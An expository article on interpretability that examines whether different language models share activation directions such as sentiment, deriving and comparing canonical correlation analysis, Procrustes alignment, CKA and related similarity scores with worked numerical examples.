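# Whether language models share the same directions: evidence from aligning raw activations

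## What it means for two models to share a direction

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a long vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Much of interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, rests on the idea that particular directions in the space of activations stand for particular concepts, such as whether a text is positive or negative in tone. Many papers also claim that separately trained models arrive at the same directions, or at the same arrangement of them. If they do, a method for reading or steering one model could also work on another. The claim that models share directions is hard to state precisely, since two models have no coordinates in common.

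### Activations and directions

Most current language models are transformers, which keep one running vector for each token, called the residual stream. The activations at successive layers are snapshots of this vector. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes how it works. The stream starts as the sum of one vector for the token and one for its position. Each layer computes an update from the current value and adds it to the stream, and the model predicts the next token from the final value. The number of coordinates, called the width, is the same at every layer but differs between models. It is 512 in Pythia-70m, 768 in Pythia-160m, 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B and 4,096 in Llama 3 8B.

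In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) defined a direction as a linear combination of the neurons in a layer. In practice, it is a unit vector v with as many entries as the activation h, and the projection v·h gives one number per input. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares these numbers to the positions of sliders.

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small open models. One of their methods takes the average activation at positive adjectives, in sentences such as "I thought this movie was incredible", and subtracts the average at negative adjectives. Another sorts the activations of 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives into two clusters without using the labels, and takes the line between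 the cluster centres. A direction found from so few English words still gave sensible readings on the opening of Harry Potter in French. In GPT-2 small, the most extreme projections agreed with GPT-4's labels 78 to 89% of the time, depending on the method. The direction also affects the model's predictions. The researchers took pairs of film-review phrases with opposite sentiment and, at one layer of Pythia-1.4b, swapped only the projection onto their best direction. The predicted sentiment flipped in 53.5% of cases, against 0.6% for a random direction.

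The idea that models represent features as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong form, in which networks represent every feature they use as a direction, from a weak form, in which they do so for some features. The strong form has counterexamples. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. The weak form is hard to refute, and finding a direction for one concept in one model is little evidence that other concepts or models have one. The result also depends on how one defines the concept. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers distinguished black stones from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but "mine" from "yours" with 99%. Two models can share a sentiment direction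 only if each has one, and even sentiment may need more than one direction. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) holds the event in a text fixed and examines whether the gap between its positive and negative versions changes with the way the language is used.

### Why a cosine between two models means nothing by default

Within one model, the cosine of the angle between two directions measures how closely they align. Tigges and colleagues found cosines from 0.73 to 0.99 among the sentiment directions that their five methods produced in the first layer of GPT-2 small, and at most 0.02 between any of these and a random direction. The cosine is undefined for vectors of different lengths, so it can't compare a sentiment vector from Pythia-160m, which has 768 entries, with one from Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304.

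Even if two models have residual streams of the same width, their directions can't be compared coordinate by coordinate. Every component of a transformer reads from and writes to the residual stream through a matrix. As Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) explain in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, one can therefore apply an invertible linear map to the whole stream, build the compensating map into those matrices, and get a model that computes the same function in different coordinates. Normalisation layers limit the maps that preserve the function exactly to, roughly, rotations and reflections. When Elhage and colleagues did this to a trained model with a random rotation R, its loss barely changed.

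If v is the sentiment direction in the original model, the sentiment direction in the rotated copy is Rv. For a random rotation in d dimensions, the cosine between v and Rv averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√d, which is about 0.04 when d is 768. So two models that always give the same outputs can have sentiment directions with a cosine near zero.

Models fine-tuned from a common parent are an exception, because they start from the same coordinates. The axes of a trained model are also not quite as interchangeable as the symmetry suggests. In a model with 1,280 coordinates, Elhage and colleagues found 20 to 60 with extreme values at a typical layer. They provisionally attributed these to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* later reported that a small model trained with plain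 stochastic gradient descent has no such coordinates. These findings are a reason to look at individual axes within one model, but not to expect coordinate 300 in that model to correspond to coordinate 300 in another.

### A ladder of claims

Comparing directions across two models requires deciding which differences between the models count as only changes of coordinates. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that this choice is part of the claim and that published analyses rarely state it. In the table below, a is model A's activation for some input and b is model B's activation for the same input, each with its model's average activation subtracted. The first four claims are ordered from strongest to weakest, and the last is a different kind of claim.

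| Claim | Relation between a and b | What the models have in common | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same axes | b ≈ Pa, where P only reorders coordinates | Individual coordinates | One-to-one matching of units by correlation |
| Same geometry | b ≈ sQa, where Q is a rotation or reflection and s a scale | Angles and relative distances | Procrustes alignment, which finds the best Q |
| Same linear information | b ≈ Ma, where M is any invertible matrix | Whatever a linear read-out can recover | Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the best-matching pairs of read-outs |
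| Same neighbours | No map required | Which inputs lie close together | Overlap of nearest-neighbour lists |
| Interchangeable states | Any fitted map, usually a linear one | The effect on later computation | Running one model on the other's activations, or moving a direction across |

The architecture gives no reason to expect two models to share axes in the residual stream. Shared axes are more plausible for the neurons inside a layer, because a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately.

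If the two models' geometries agree up to a rotation, the angle between the sentiment direction and a formality direction, for example, is the same in both. Procrustes alignment tests this by fitting the rotation. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is also unaffected by rotations and rescalings, but it compares the two models' tables of similarities between inputs instead of fitting a rotation.

An invertible linear map M from model A to model B need not preserve angles. Two directions that are perpendicular in A may lie ten degrees apart in B, although any property that a linear read-out can recover from A can also be recovered by a linear read-out from B. The word "direction" also becomes ambiguous. Yao and colleagues distinguish a displacement v, the vector one adds to an activation to make the text more positive, from a read-out w, the vector one projects onto to measure sentiment. Under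 M, v becomes Mv and w becomes (M⁻¹)ᵀw. These two rules coincide when M is a rotation, because the inverse of a rotation is its transpose, but they differ for a general M. Anyone who claims that two models share a direction up to a linear map therefore needs to specify whether that direction is a displacement or a read-out.

Claims about shared directions must be more limited when two models have different widths, because no invertible linear map exists between a space of 768 dimensions and one of 2,304. CCA can find at most as many matched pairs of read-outs as the narrower model has coordinates, and Procrustes alignment requires first bringing both sets of activations to the same number of dimensions.

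To test the neighbour claim, one lists the k closest other inputs to each input in model A and in model B, then averages the overlap between the two lists. This claim sits below the other three because neighbour agreement gives the least information about directions. Its place under the linear claim is a little misleading, though, because neither implies the other. A linear map can stretch a space enough to change which points are near which, so Yao and colleagues class neighbour agreement as preserved by rotation and uniform scaling but not by a general linear map. Conversely, if a flat strip of paper is rolled up loosely, each point keeps its nearest neighbours, but position along the strip is no longer linear in the coordinates, so a linear read-out can't recover it as it could when the strip was flat.

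Model stitching tests whether one model's states can replace another's, which a correlation cannot show. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) describes the technique, which Lenc and Vedaldi used on vision networks in 2015. The experimenter runs model A up to some layer, passes the activation through a fitted affine map (a linear map plus a constant), and lets the remaining layers of model B finish the computation. If the hybrid performs well, the two models' states are compatible at that point once the fitted map is applied.

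Even within a single model, being able to read a concept off a direction does not guarantee that the direction affects the model's output. Tigges and colleagues found that a logistic-regression direction was the most accurate read-out of sentiment in GPT-2 small, at 89%. In Pythia-1.4b, swapping activations along a direction found by the same method flipped only 16.8% of film-review predictions, compared with 53.5% for a direction optimised for its causal effect. The 89% and 16.8% come from different models, so the contrast is rough, but the gap is large.

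### From convergent learning to the Platonic hypothesis

The question predates large language models. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image-recognition networks that differed only in their random starting weights and reached accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. They ran the same images through all four and paired units from the same layer of different networks by how strongly their activations correlated. In the first layer, the correlations between paired units ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3, so some units had near-perfect counterparts and others had no close counterpart. Groups of units tended to span the same small subspaces in different networks, while the individual units differed. They suggested that one network might use six filters for faces where another uses five. They also asked whether one network's space might simply be a rotated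 version of another's, which is the geometry claim in the table.

In 2020, Olah and colleagues conjectured that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. They called this conjecture universality and presented it as deliberately speculative.

The best-known version of the idea is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that networks trained for different purposes, and on data as different as images and text, are coming to represent their inputs in the same way because each is approaching the same statistical model of the world. The name refers to Plato's cave, with images and texts as the shadows. Their main evidence was the overlap between models' neighbour lists. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more of a benchmark's tasks were also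 more similar to one another. For Wikipedia images with captions, the better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its neighbour lists for the captions matched a vision model's lists for the images.

The original evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis concerns which inputs are neighbours, among vision models and between images and text. It does not establish that a sentiment direction in one language model has a counterpart in another. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) describes the hypothesis as convergence "up to some transform", and according to Yao and colleagues, whether it is true depends on which transforms one allows. Later work has made the original result look narrower. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that the link between performance and similarity is limited to the neighbour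 measure, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes an "Aristotelian" view instead.

### Building paired activations

All the tests that compare activations start from two matrices with matching rows. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls them X, with n rows and d₁ columns, and Y, with n rows and d₂ columns. Row i of X is model A's activation for input i, and row i of Y is model B's activation for the same input. With 10,000 inputs to Pythia-160m and Gemma-2-2B, X is 10,000 by 768 and Y is 10,000 by 2,304. The rows correspond by construction, and the fit determines how the columns correspond.

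Many studies train a sparse autoencoder on each model first instead of comparing X and Y directly. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The main comparisons in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) use dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 entries. Each dictionary is also trained and has its own quirks, so it can create or hide agreement between two models, which is the main reason to measure on the raw activations.

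The choice of texts limits what the result can mean. Yao and colleagues point out that two models may show the same structure on one collection of inputs and differ on others. Film reviews written to a template vary in little except sentiment, and two models may show the same structure on them only for that reason.

The researcher must then decide what each row represents. If both models use the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, every token can supply a row. Lan and colleagues compared only such models. Tokenizers from different families cut text in different places. One might split "unhappiness" into "un" and "happiness", another into "unhapp" and "iness". In that case, a researcher can keep only the positions where both tokenizers end a token at the same character, here the end of the word. In models that process text from left to right, both activations at that position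 reflect the same text up to that point.

The alternative is to pool each text into one row, using either the last token or the average over all tokens. Averaging dilutes whatever a model holds at only a few positions. Tigges and colleagues found that models collect sentiment at commas, full stops and names, so discarding punctuation as noise may remove part of the signal. When they removed the sentiment direction at every position, a model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy on film reviews, and commas alone accounted for 36 of those percentage points.

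It also matters where in the model directions are read. Yao and colleagues show that applying any invertible map to the query vectors and undoing it in the key vectors, which together determine the tokens that attention draws on, leaves the model's function unchanged. Angles between directions there therefore depend on the particular parameters that training reached. The residual stream, where directions are usually read, does not have this problem.

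Comparing directions across models also requires choosing which layers to compare. Pythia-70m has 6 layers and Gemma-2-9B has 42, so layer numbers do not correspond across models. One can match layers by relative depth, or score every layer of one model against every layer of the other, as Lan and colleagues did. For Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the second method gives 26 × 42 = 1,092 pairs, and anyone who reports the best pair has already searched for agreement before fitting any map. For sentiment, there is some reason to prefer the middle layers, where Tigges and colleagues found that directions from toy sentences generalised best to real reviews.

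## Canonical correlation analysis on raw activations

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) takes two models' activations for the same inputs, X and Y, and finds the linear read-out of X and the linear read-out of Y that correlate most strongly with each other. It then finds the best pair among the read-outs uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on. Harold Hotelling introduced CCA in 1936. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) describes one of his data sets, which contained schoolchildren's reading speed, reading power, arithmetic speed and arithmetic power. Hotelling wanted to know what reading and arithmetic ability had in common.

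### Derivation

Let w be a read-out of A and w′ a read-out of B, so that each input gives two numbers, w·a and w′·b. CCA finds the w and w′ that maximise the correlation between these numbers across inputs.

1. Centre the data by subtracting each column's mean from X and Y. Then compute A's covariance matrix S = XᵀX/n, B's covariance matrix T = YᵀY/n, and the cross-covariance K = XᵀY/n, which holds the covariance of every coordinate in A with every coordinate in B. The correlation to maximise is wᵀKw′ / √(wᵀSw · w′ᵀTw′).
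2. Whiten each side. Multiplying A's activations by S^(−1/2), the inverse square root of the covariance matrix, divides each principal component by its standard deviation. (Principal components are perpendicular directions of variation, ordered by variance.) The whitened activations have variance 1 in every direction and uncorrelated coordinates. T^(−1/2) does the same for B.
3. Take the singular value decomposition of the whitened cross-covariance, C = S^(−1/2) K T^(−1/2). After whitening, a read-out with variance 1 is simply a unit vector, so the correlation becomes uᵀCu′ for unit vectors u and u′. The decomposition gives the largest value this can take and the pair u₁, u′₁ that reaches it, then the largest value for vectors perpendicular to those, and so on.
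4. Read off the results. The singular values ρ₁ ≥ ρ₂ ≥ … are the canonical correlations, and they lie between 0 and 1. In the original coordinates, the read-outs are wᵢ = S^(−1/2)uᵢ and w′ᵢ = T^(−1/2)u′ᵢ.

Among the read-outs from both models, each correlates only with its partner in the other model. Step 2 requires S and T to be invertible, so there must be more inputs than either model has coordinates.

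### A two-dimensional example

Suppose that each model has only two coordinates and that 16 texts vary in sentiment s, formality f, and two other properties, g and h. Each property is +1 or −1, and the texts cover every combination once, so the properties have mean zero and are uncorrelated. Model A stores a = (2s + f, s + 2f), which leaves out g and h. Model B stores b = (4s + 3g, 30f + 40h).

The three matrices are S = [5, 4; 4, 5], T = [25, 0; 0, 2500] and K = [8, 30; 4, 60], with semicolons separating rows. The principal components of S lie along (1, 1) and (1, −1), with variances 9 and 1, so S^(−1/2) = ⅓[2, −1; −1, 2]. Multiplying K on the left by S^(−1/2) gives [4, 0; 0, 30]. B's coordinates are already uncorrelated, so whitening B only requires dividing the columns of this product by B's standard deviations, 5 and 50, which gives C = [0.8, 0; 0, 0.6].

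C is diagonal, so its diagonal entries are the canonical correlations, 0.8 and 0.6. The first read-out of A is w₁ = (2/3, −1/3), which recovers s exactly, and its partner in B is the first coordinate divided by 5. Single coordinates correlate less strongly, at 0.72 for the first pair and 0.54 for the second. *SharedSAE* (2026) reports a much lower median absolute correlation, 0.14, when pairing residual-stream coordinates across four real language models by best correlation.

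CCA returns directions for reading a shared factor from activations, which can differ from the directions in which activations move when that factor changes. In the example, a change in sentiment moves A's activation along (2, 1), while the read-out direction w₁ points along (2, −1), 53 degrees away. Multiplying w₁ by the covariance matrix S gives the direction of movement, since Sw₁ = (2, 1). The same rule holds in Bach and Jordan's probabilistic version of CCA, which Karakasis and Saad describe. This version assumes that shared hidden factors act linearly on both models' activations, with separate noise in each. In its standard solution, the estimated effect of factor i on A is proportional to Swᵢ. Someone steering a model with a canonical direction should therefore add Swᵢ rather than wᵢ.

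### What an invertible map leaves unchanged

If we replace every activation a in model A with Ga, where G is any invertible matrix, the read-out (G⁻¹)ᵀw gives the same value for every input as w did before. CCA depends only on the values that linear read-outs can produce, so the canonical correlations stay the same. In matrix terms, replacing a with Ga multiplies C by a rotation or reflection, which does not change its singular values.

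We can check this on the example by rescaling B's two coordinates to variance 1 and then rotating them by 53 degrees. C becomes [0.48, 0.64; −0.48, 0.36]. Every entry has changed, but the rows are perpendicular with lengths 0.8 and 0.6, so the singular values are still 0.8 and 0.6.

Hotelling also interpreted this geometrically. With n inputs, each read-out is a point in n-dimensional space, and the read-outs of one model form a linear subspace. The canonical correlations are the cosines of the angles between A's subspace and B's.

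Because of this invariance, CCA ignores the angles between directions within a model and the variance along each direction. B's formality coordinate has 100 times the variance of its sentiment coordinate, so it almost entirely determines which texts lie close together in B, but CCA ranks it second. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argue in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that this discards meaningful information. Networks trained from different random starts have similar large principal components, and a score with this invariance cannot distinguish two networks that match only in their large components from two that match only in their small ones. They add that training depends on scale, because gradient descent learns fastest along high-variance directions. However, variance is an imperfect guide to what a model uses. In a residual stream where a few coordinates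 take extreme values, a concept can matter to the output while contributing little of the total variance.

Kornblith and colleagues also proved that any score with this invariance is the same for all full-rank models with at least as many coordinates as there are inputs, so it can't distinguish between them. CCA has a problem even at smaller widths. *Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample support* (2016) notes that some sample canonical correlations equal exactly 1 whenever the two widths add up to more than the number of inputs. For Pythia-160m and Gemma-2-2B, this happens with fewer than 3,072 inputs.

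### What the canonical correlations bound

The 16 texts in the example are the whole population. In practice, the texts are a sample from a larger distribution, and the population canonical correlations are the values that the full distribution would give. From here on, ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on refer to these population values.

No linear read-out of A can correlate above ρ₁ with any linear read-out of B on that distribution. If ρ₁ is 0.8, linear sentiment probes in the two models cannot correlate at 0.9, however they were trained. A high ρ₁ does not show that the models share a sentiment direction, since the most correlated pair of read-outs may track text length or language. Regressing a particular read-out of A on B's activations gives a tighter limit for that read-out. In the example, A's first coordinate can reach a correlation of at most 0.76 with a linear read-out of B.

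If k read-outs from one model are paired with k from the other, and the read-outs within each model are mutually uncorrelated, the k correlations add up to at most ρ₁ + … + ρₖ. This is because whitening makes uncorrelated read-outs perpendicular, and with k perpendicular read-outs in each model, the correlations given by C cannot add up to more than the sum of its k largest singular values.

The second-best pair can correlate at more than ρ₂, which is 0.6 here. For example, if one reads (s + f)/√2 and (s − f)/√2 from A and takes the same two combinations of B's whitened coordinates, both pairs correlate at 0.7, and the total is still 1.4. The limit on the total holds only if the read-outs are uncorrelated with each other. Otherwise, one could count the best pair twice and reach 1.6. Probes for related concepts such as sentiment and politeness usually correlate, so for a list of such probes,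 only the limit of ρ₁ on each one holds.

### In-sample and held-out values

Two numbers computed from a finite sample lie on either side of ρ₁ on average. The first is the in-sample value, the correlation that CCA reports on the data used to fit it. CCA picks the best pair of directions for that sample, so this value is at least as high as the true best pair's correlation on the same sample. The true best pair's correlation averages out to ρ₁, apart from a bias of order 1/n that is tiny compared with the gain from fitting hundreds of coefficients, so the in-sample value is above ρ₁ in expectation.

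The second number is the held-out value, computed by fitting the pair on one set of inputs and measuring its correlation on others. The fitted pair's population correlation cannot exceed ρ₁, which is the maximum over all pairs, so the held-out value lies below ρ₁ in expectation. Cross-validation averages this value over several splits, and *Regularised Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2024) gives the formula. For several pairs, the paper gives two options. One is to correlate each fitted pair separately on the held-out data. The other is to project the held-out data onto all k fitted read-outs and run CCA again within that small space, which gives slightly higher correlations because it involves some refitting.

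In *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares*, Helmer, Warrington and colleagues (2024) tested in-sample and cross-validated estimates on simulated data with a known true correlation. The in-sample estimates were too high and the cross-validated ones too low by a similar amount, and the in-sample estimates approached the true correlation as the sample grew. The midpoint of the two is not guaranteed to be accurate for activations, because the simulations used normally distributed data with a single shared direction.

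The gap between in-sample and test correlations can be so wide that we learn almost nothing from the two values together. *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression* repeated a well-known analysis relating brain connectivity to clinical symptoms. The first two canonical correlations were 0.99 and 0.98 in-sample and about 0 on test data. The analysis had roughly 1.3 subjects per variable, and the researchers had already picked the 150 connectivity measures, out of about 30,000, that correlated best with symptoms in the same subjects.

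The directions are even less reliable than the correlations. Helmer and colleagues found that at small sample sizes, read-outs fitted to independent samples from the same population had an average cosine similarity close to 0. They estimated that a typical brain-behaviour study has about five samples per variable, counting the variables on both sides, and found that this is often too few. By the same count, the 10,000 inputs to Pythia-160m and Gemma-2-2B in the earlier example give only 3.3 per coordinate. Language-model researchers can collect far more samples than neuroscientists can. *Canonical correlation coefficients of high-dimensional Gaussian vectors* (2017) notes that at fixed width, the sample values converge to the population values as the number of samples grows. But tokens from one text resemble each other, so a million tokens from a thousand texts provide much less information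 than a million independent samples.

Tokens from the same text resemble each other, so a held-out value can be unreliable if some tokens of a text are in the fitting set and others are in the test set. The split should therefore be by text. The highest held-out value from a search over layer pairs may also exceed the ρ₁ of the pair it came from.

### Thresholded features can exceed the bound

A sparse autoencoder computes each feature by taking a linear read-out of the activation, adding a constant and, in the simplest design, setting negative results to zero. The limit of ρ₁ applies to the linear read-out but not to the thresholded feature, because thresholding makes the feature a non-linear function of the activation.

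Suppose two models have one coordinate each. In each model, the coordinate is +1 or −1 at random, independently of the other model. One text in 100 is about a rare topic, which adds 5 to the coordinate in both models. Each model has only one linear read-out, and the two read-outs correlate at 0.20. If we subtract 3 from each coordinate and set negative results to zero, the resulting features are zero on ordinary texts and positive on the rare topic, and they correlate at 0.80. The correlation rises because most of the linear read-out's variance comes from noise, which the threshold removes on ordinary texts.

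Gebelein introduced the maximal correlation in 1941. It is the largest correlation that any function of one variable, linear or not, can have with any function of another. *A Simple Method for Obtaining the Maximal Correlation Coefficient and Related Characterizations* (2012) credits Gebelein and Lancaster with the result that, for two jointly normal variables, the maximal correlation equals the absolute value of the ordinary correlation. *Tensorizing maximal correlations* (2010) states that for two jointly Gaussian vectors the best functions are linear, so the maximal correlation is the first canonical correlation, ρ₁. If two models' activations were jointly Gaussian, ρ₁ would therefore also be an upper limit on the correlation between their sparse-autoencoder features.

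Activations aren't Gaussian. Weekdays can form a circle, for example, and some coordinates have a few extreme values. A study could therefore correctly find matched features correlating at 0.9 when ρ₁ is 0.8. A sparse, non-linear code also seems able to carry more from one model to another than a linear map can. *SharedSAE* trains a single feature dictionary for four language models and tests how well one model's activations predict another's. Predictions through the shared features explained 72.6% of the variance on average, against 61.0% for a linear map fitted directly between the residual streams on 1.7 million token positions. The linear map was worse for all twelve ordered pairs of models. Explained variance is a different quantity from a correlation between two features, so this result does not show that any single pair of features correlates above ρ₁.

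### Summarising many correlations in one number

Comparing Pythia-160m with Gemma-2-2B produces 768 canonical correlations. Most studies reduce them to one score. The table lists the common scores for the worked example, where c is the number of canonical correlations.

| Score | How to compute it | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| First | ρ₁ | 0.80 |
| Mean | (ρ₁ + … + ρ_c)/c | 0.70 |
| Mean squared | (ρ₁² + … + ρ_c²)/c | 0.50 |
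| SVCCA | Keep the principal components that explain 99% of the variance on each side, then take the mean | 0.60 |
| PWCCA | Weighted mean, with larger weights for read-outs that account for more of one model's activations | 0.70 with A's weights, 0.62 with B's |

*Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) compares neurons linked to repetition and sycophancy across language models, using the first canonical correlation as its primary score and random neurons as a baseline. This is the right score for finding the highest possible correlation between one read-out from each model. But a single property of the texts that both models represent is enough to bring it close to 1, even if the other 767 correlations are zero.

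The mean canonical correlation weights every pair of directions equally, so it can't distinguish a few strong correlations from many weak ones. It is 0.25 for 50 perfect correlations and 150 zeros, and also for 200 correlations of 0.25. *SVCCA*, by Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), describes a related problem in which a 50-dimensional space is compared with two 200-dimensional spaces that each contain all 50 of its dimensions. The other 150 dimensions are noise in one space and useful in the other, but the canonical correlations are identical in both comparisons.

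Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) show in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that, for two models of equal width, the mean squared canonical correlation is the normalised average agreement between the models' best linear read-outs, over all the targets one might try to decode. This average treats the target values for different inputs as uncorrelated, so most targets are arbitrary labellings of the texts. Two models can therefore have a low score even if their read-outs agree closely on sentiment and every other concept that anyone has named.

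Raghu and colleagues proposed SVCCA (singular vector CCA) to remove directions that carry mostly noise before averaging the correlations. In an image-recognition network, the first 25 directions it found gave nearly the same accuracy as all 512 neurons of a layer. However, SVCCA misses any agreement in the low-variance directions it removes. In the example, formality and h make up 99.01% of B's variance, so keeping 99% of the variance deletes B's sentiment coordinate, which was the better match. The appendix of the SVCCA paper instead applies the 99% threshold to the singular values, whose squares are the variances. With that rule, B keeps both coordinates and the score is 0.70. Kornblith and colleagues note that SVCCA is unchanged by an invertible map only if the map does not alter which subspace is kept. Other studies fix the number of components instead. *Real Images, Worse Judgments*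 (2026), which compares a vision-language model's hidden states for the same words in different image contexts, standardises each coordinate and keeps ten components, so it misses any agreement outside those ten.

PWCCA (projection-weighted CCA) keeps every direction but weights them unequally. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) introduced it in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, because the plain mean underestimates similarity when networks leave many of their dimensions unused. The weight of read-out i is the sum of the absolute values of its inner products with each coordinate of one model across the inputs, rescaled so that all the weights sum to 1. In a synthetic test with a shared signal and unshared noise, the plain mean fell as the number of noise dimensions grew, SVCCA fell less, and PWCCA barely changed. However, the score depends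 on which model supplies the weights, as the last row of the table shows. It can even change under a rotation of that model's activations, because a sum of absolute values depends on the axes. A PWCCA score of 0.7 also doesn't limit the correlation of any single read-out, since the score is a weighted average of correlations that may include some near 1.

### Ridge-regularised CCA

When a direction has almost no variance, whitening divides by a number close to zero and magnifies any noise in that direction. Ridge-regularised CCA adds a constant λ to the variance in every direction, replacing S with S + λI and T with T + λI before whitening. *A Tutorial on Canonical Correlation Methods* (2017) traces the idea to Vinod's 1976 work on samples that are too small, and describes how to choose λ by cross-validation. The cross-validation has to use only the fitting data, so that the data used for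 the final held-out value doesn't influence λ.

The penalty shrinks a principal component with variance x by a factor of √(x/(x + λ)), so it hardly affects large components and nearly removes small ones. With λ = 25 on B's side of the example and no penalty on A's, the singular value for sentiment falls from 0.8 to 0.57 while the one for formality stays at 0.60, so formality becomes the first pair. The penalised singular values are also no longer correlations. Harvey and colleagues describe a version with (1 − α)S + αI, which moves from a CCA-based score at α = 0 to linear CKA at α = 1, so choosing the strength of the penalty also means choosing how much weight to give variance.

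Because ρ₁ is the maximum correlation over all pairs of directions, the held-out correlation of a ridge-fitted pair is still below ρ₁ in expectation. With few rows, it is often higher than that of the unpenalised fit, so ridge is useful for raising the lower end of the bracket. Ridge cannot supply the upper end, because the penalised fit no longer maximises the correlation in the sample. In the example, its first pair has a correlation of 0.6 when 0.8 is possible.

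## Procrustes alignment on raw activations

Unlike CCA, Procrustes alignment cannot stretch or shrink individual directions to improve the match. High-variance directions therefore have more influence on a Procrustes fit, and the two methods can give very different results for the same pair of models.

### The best rotation

Let X and Y be centred activation matrices of equal width d, with one row per input. We want the orthogonal matrix R, meaning a rotation or reflection, that minimises ‖XR − Y‖², the sum of the squared entries of XR − Y. Expanding the square gives

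‖XR − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(RᵀXᵀY),

where tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on R, because a rotation does not change the norm of X. The best R is therefore the one that maximises the trace.

Let XᵀY = UΣVᵀ be the singular value decomposition, with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_d. Moving a matrix from one end of a product to the other doesn't change the trace, so the trace equals tr(ΣZ) = σ₁z₁₁ + … + σ_d z_dd, where Z = VᵀRᵀU. Z is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is also orthogonal and none of its entries exceeds 1. The sum is therefore largest when Z is the identity matrix, which gives R = UVᵀ. The maximum is σ₁ + … + σ_d, the nuclear norm of XᵀY.

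Peter Schönemann published this solution in 1966, and researchers still use it unchanged. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026), for example, uses it to rotate a language model's activations for texts in other languages onto its activations for the same texts in English. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, rotate Y onto X instead, for which the answer is VUᵀ. (Their lemma prints UVᵀ, but their proof has the right order.)

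If we first divide X and Y by their norms, the best achievable match is

Procrustes score = (σ₁ + … + σ_d) / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖),

which lies between 0 and 1. The distance that remains after the rotation is √(2 − 2 × score). If we also fit the overall scale, the rotated activations of one model explain a share of the other's variance equal to the score squared, so a score of 0.7 corresponds to 49%. Like an in-sample canonical correlation, the score is an optimised upper bound and can be high by chance.

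The singular values also limit the covariances between individual directions. If we pair k perpendicular unit directions in one model with k such directions in the other, the covariances of the pairs add up to at most (σ₁ + … + σ_k)/n. CCA limits correlations in the same way, but correlations do not depend on how much each direction varies. In the 16-text example from the CCA section, the mean canonical correlation is 0.70, but the Procrustes score is only 0.46. The Procrustes score is lower because most of model B's variance lies in one coordinate, and more than half of that coordinate's variance comes from a property that model A does not store.

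### Linear CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap

In linear CKA, model A's table of similarities is XXᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is the dot product of A's activations for inputs i and j, and model B's is YYᵀ. Linear CKA is the cosine between the two tables when each is written out as one long vector. Kornblith and colleagues show that this equals

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

The numerator of CKA is σ₁² + … + σ_d², the sum of the squares of the singular values in the Procrustes score, so the largest ones get even more weight. In terms of principal components, CKA compares every component of A with every component of B and weights each comparison by the product of their variances.

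Like CKA, the Procrustes distance can be computed without fitting a rotation between the two sets of activations. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) proves that it equals the Bures distance between XXᵀ and YYᵀ, an established distance for positive semidefinite matrices. The Procrustes score can therefore be computed from the same two matrices that CKA uses.

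Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is the average share of an input's k nearest neighbours that two models have in common. It depends only on which inputs are closest, not on how close they are.

### Two examples with opposite results

Let s, f, g and h be uncorrelated properties of the texts, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

In the first example, the models share a high-variance axis and nothing else. Model A stores (10s, g) and model B stores (10s, h), so the shared axis has variance 100 and the unshared axis has variance 1. The covariance between the models is 100 on the first axis and 0 on the second, and each model's total variance is 101. The Procrustes score is 100/101 ≈ 0.99, although the canonical correlations are 1 and 0.

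In the second example, the models store the same two properties at different scales. Model A stores (10s, f) and model B stores (s, 10f). The covariance between the models is now 10 on each axis, so the Procrustes score is 20/101 = 0.20, although both canonical correlations are 1. A rotation cannot shrink A's sentiment axis or stretch its formality axis, and a quarter turn would only match A's sentiment with B's formality.

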